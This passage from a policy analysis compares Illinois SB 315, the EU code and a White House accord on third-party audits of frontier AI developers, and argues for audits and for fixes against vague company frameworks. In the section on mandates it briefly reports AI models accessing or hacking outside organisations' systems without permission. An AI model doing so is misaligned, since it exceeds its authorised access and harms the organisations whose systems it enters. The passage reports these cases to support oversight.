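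The list of deadlines doesn't name any auditors. OpenAI could cite its pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and Anthropic could cite its work with METR or Accenture. If such arrangements meet the accord's requirements, those two companies may have little left to do by the deadline. The accord would change more at Meta and xAI, which Brundage and colleagues found had worked less consistently with outside assessors.

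The accord may have slightly more legal force than it appears to. California's SB 53 and Illinois law both ban materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that announced an independent audit that never took place could therefore break state law, even though the audit was voluntary. But neither state could punish a company for honestly announcing a weak audit.

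The signatories disagree about what comes next. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

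### The three regimes compared

Only Illinois, the EU and the White House accord call for developers to bring in outside assessors, so the table leaves out the other measures.

| | Illinois SB 315 | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to be assessed | Developers above the computing and revenue thresholds | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk | The six signatories |
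| Criteria | The developer's own framework, plus duties to publish and not to mislead | Listed systemic risks, with limits that the developer sets | The controls the company has chosen |
| Who chooses the assessor | The developer | The developer | The company |
| Who pays | The developer may, if the fee doesn't depend on the result | Usually the developer | Not stated |
| Independence | No financial interest either way; other conflicts disclosed | Required, with no cap on income from one client | Required but not defined |
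| Access | "Reasonably necessary" materials | Enough access to the model, information and time | Not stated |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | Possibly a summary | Nothing required |
| Who checks the assessor | Nobody | The Commission can run its own evaluation | Nobody |
| Penalty for having no assessment | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None for leaving the code, but large fines for breaking the AI Act | None |

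All three let the developer choose its assessor. The experiments described earlier suggest that this is the most damaging part of the usual arrangement. Illinois could fix it with a small amendment that let the attorney general appoint the auditor and bill the developer. The accord's signatories could get some of the same benefit by letting the independent board committee choose the assessor, without involving the managers who run the controls.

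### Federal proposals

Federal law doesn't require audits of frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act and several other bills are pending, but they will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends. On the day of the accord, an objection stopped a bill that would have made reviews mandatory.

The bills differ in who would do the checking. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems. A developer that released one without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day, so a week of fines would exceed the most Illinois could charge for two missed audits. The draft bill from June 2026 would instead rely on twice-yearly audits. If it passed before 2028, its freeze on state laws could suspend Illinois's audit requirement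 before the first audit began.

The Illinois act lets developers comply with a federal rule instead if the state finds that rule is at least as strict on incident reports and independent audits. The accord wouldn't qualify because it doesn't require either.

The federal government reviews some models itself, with the developers' consent. A presidential order in June required a framework for these voluntary reviews by 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that officials finished on time but wouldn't comment on whether they would publish it. Without the criteria, outsiders can't tell what a favourable review means. That secrecy is more worrying because the government testers report informally to the White House, as PBS News described.

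### Checking a company against its own rules

The Illinois audit and the accord both depend heavily on rules that the company wrote. Suppose two developers each release a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. The first had promised not to release such a model and had set a test score that would identify one. It has broken its rule, so it gets a bad report and, in Illinois, possibly a fine. The second had promised only to "consider appropriate safeguards", so it gets a clean report if it shows the auditor minutes of a meeting at which it did so.

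A developer that expects an audit therefore has a reason to make its promises vague. It can also change them. In Illinois, a developer that materially weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it does, the auditor will judge later decisions by the weaker rules.

A developer can greatly reduce audit quality by rewriting its framework. Suppose 60% of its serious problems also break the framework, and the auditor finds and reports 80% of those. Audit quality, measured as the share of serious problems found and reported, is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If the developer rewrites the framework so that only 20% of serious problems break it, audit quality falls to 0.16. The developer's audit reports will look better, even though the developer is no safer and the auditor is as competent and honest as before.

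Auditors still have good reason to start with a company's own rules, because there is no agreement yet on outside standards and a company can correct its own rules much faster than a legislature can correct a law. Some developers have also promised more than any legislature would have demanded, and auditors can already check whether they keep those promises as a launch date approaches.

The Illinois act also lets a determined auditor go further. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, not merely report whether they exist. Section 10 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor must also consider whether the company's public statements are true. The developer with the vague framework would violate that ban if it told customers that its model was safe when its own tests showed otherwise. It could avoid the problem by claiming very little, but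 it would then lose some of the trust it wants from an audit.

Three changes would make vague rules less attractive to developers. The auditor could be required to say whether the framework is specific enough to test, and to list any promises so vague that no evidence could show the company had broken them. The state could require developers to give notice before they weaken a rule, rather than afterwards, and have the auditor judge the year's decisions by the strictest version in force that year. It could also add a few minimum standards set outside the company, such as a basic level of security for model weights. California's working groups might be able to write these standards, and Illinois auditors could then use them as "best practices" without a new law.

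### Should audits be mandatory?

The main argument for a mandate is that the developers most in need of an audit are the least likely to volunteer. Developers can also easily weaken voluntary promises, as OpenAI did when it replaced employee-level access with narrower pilots. Recent events make self-policing harder to defend. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases of its Claude models accessing other organisations' systems without permission. According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The company's own staff had apparently found the problem, but it needed someone the executives couldn't ignore.

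A mandate would also end the disadvantage careful companies face when only they pay for audits. It would give evaluators a reason to hire and train people, since they could count on having clients in 2028.

Opponents can reply that nobody yet knows how to do these audits well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring wider expertise. But it describes effective assessment as an unsolved technical and policy problem, because tests often don't measure what assessors intend and experts don't agree on the main risks. A law could force companies to buy audits that mean very little, which the public might trust anyway.

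The shortage of auditors makes this worse, but a mandate could still expose more problems than voluntary audits. Suppose three developers each have a serious problem, and only one would volunteer for an audit. If audit quality, meaning the chance that an audit exposes the problem, is 0.54, voluntary audits would expose 0.54 problems on average. A mandate that covered all three but spread auditors so thinly that quality halved to 0.27 would expose 0.81. Quality would have to fall below 0.18 before the mandate did worse. However, lower quality would give customers less reason to trust any particular developer with a clean report.

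Another objection is that the act adds to an emerging patchwork of state rules (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The three existing laws are similar enough that this has so far been a small burden on developers. It would become a problem if several states required their own audits, because they would all draw on the same few auditors. Illinois accepts equivalent federal audits but has no such rule for audits under another state's law. States could avoid most of the duplication by agreeing to accept a single report that covered all their requirements.

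The objections apply more strongly to a demanding mandate imposed now than to the one Illinois has passed, which gives auditors more than a year to prepare, applies to only a few companies and doesn't block any product. *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* (Berlinger and Correa, 2026) nevertheless describes it as one of the most significant state-level checks on AI developers. The main problem to fix before 2028 is that nobody inspects the auditors' work. The act already requires developers to share the cost of administering it, so the state could use those fees to pay for a few inspections. With perhaps six to ten audits a year, two inspectors could examine a good share of them.
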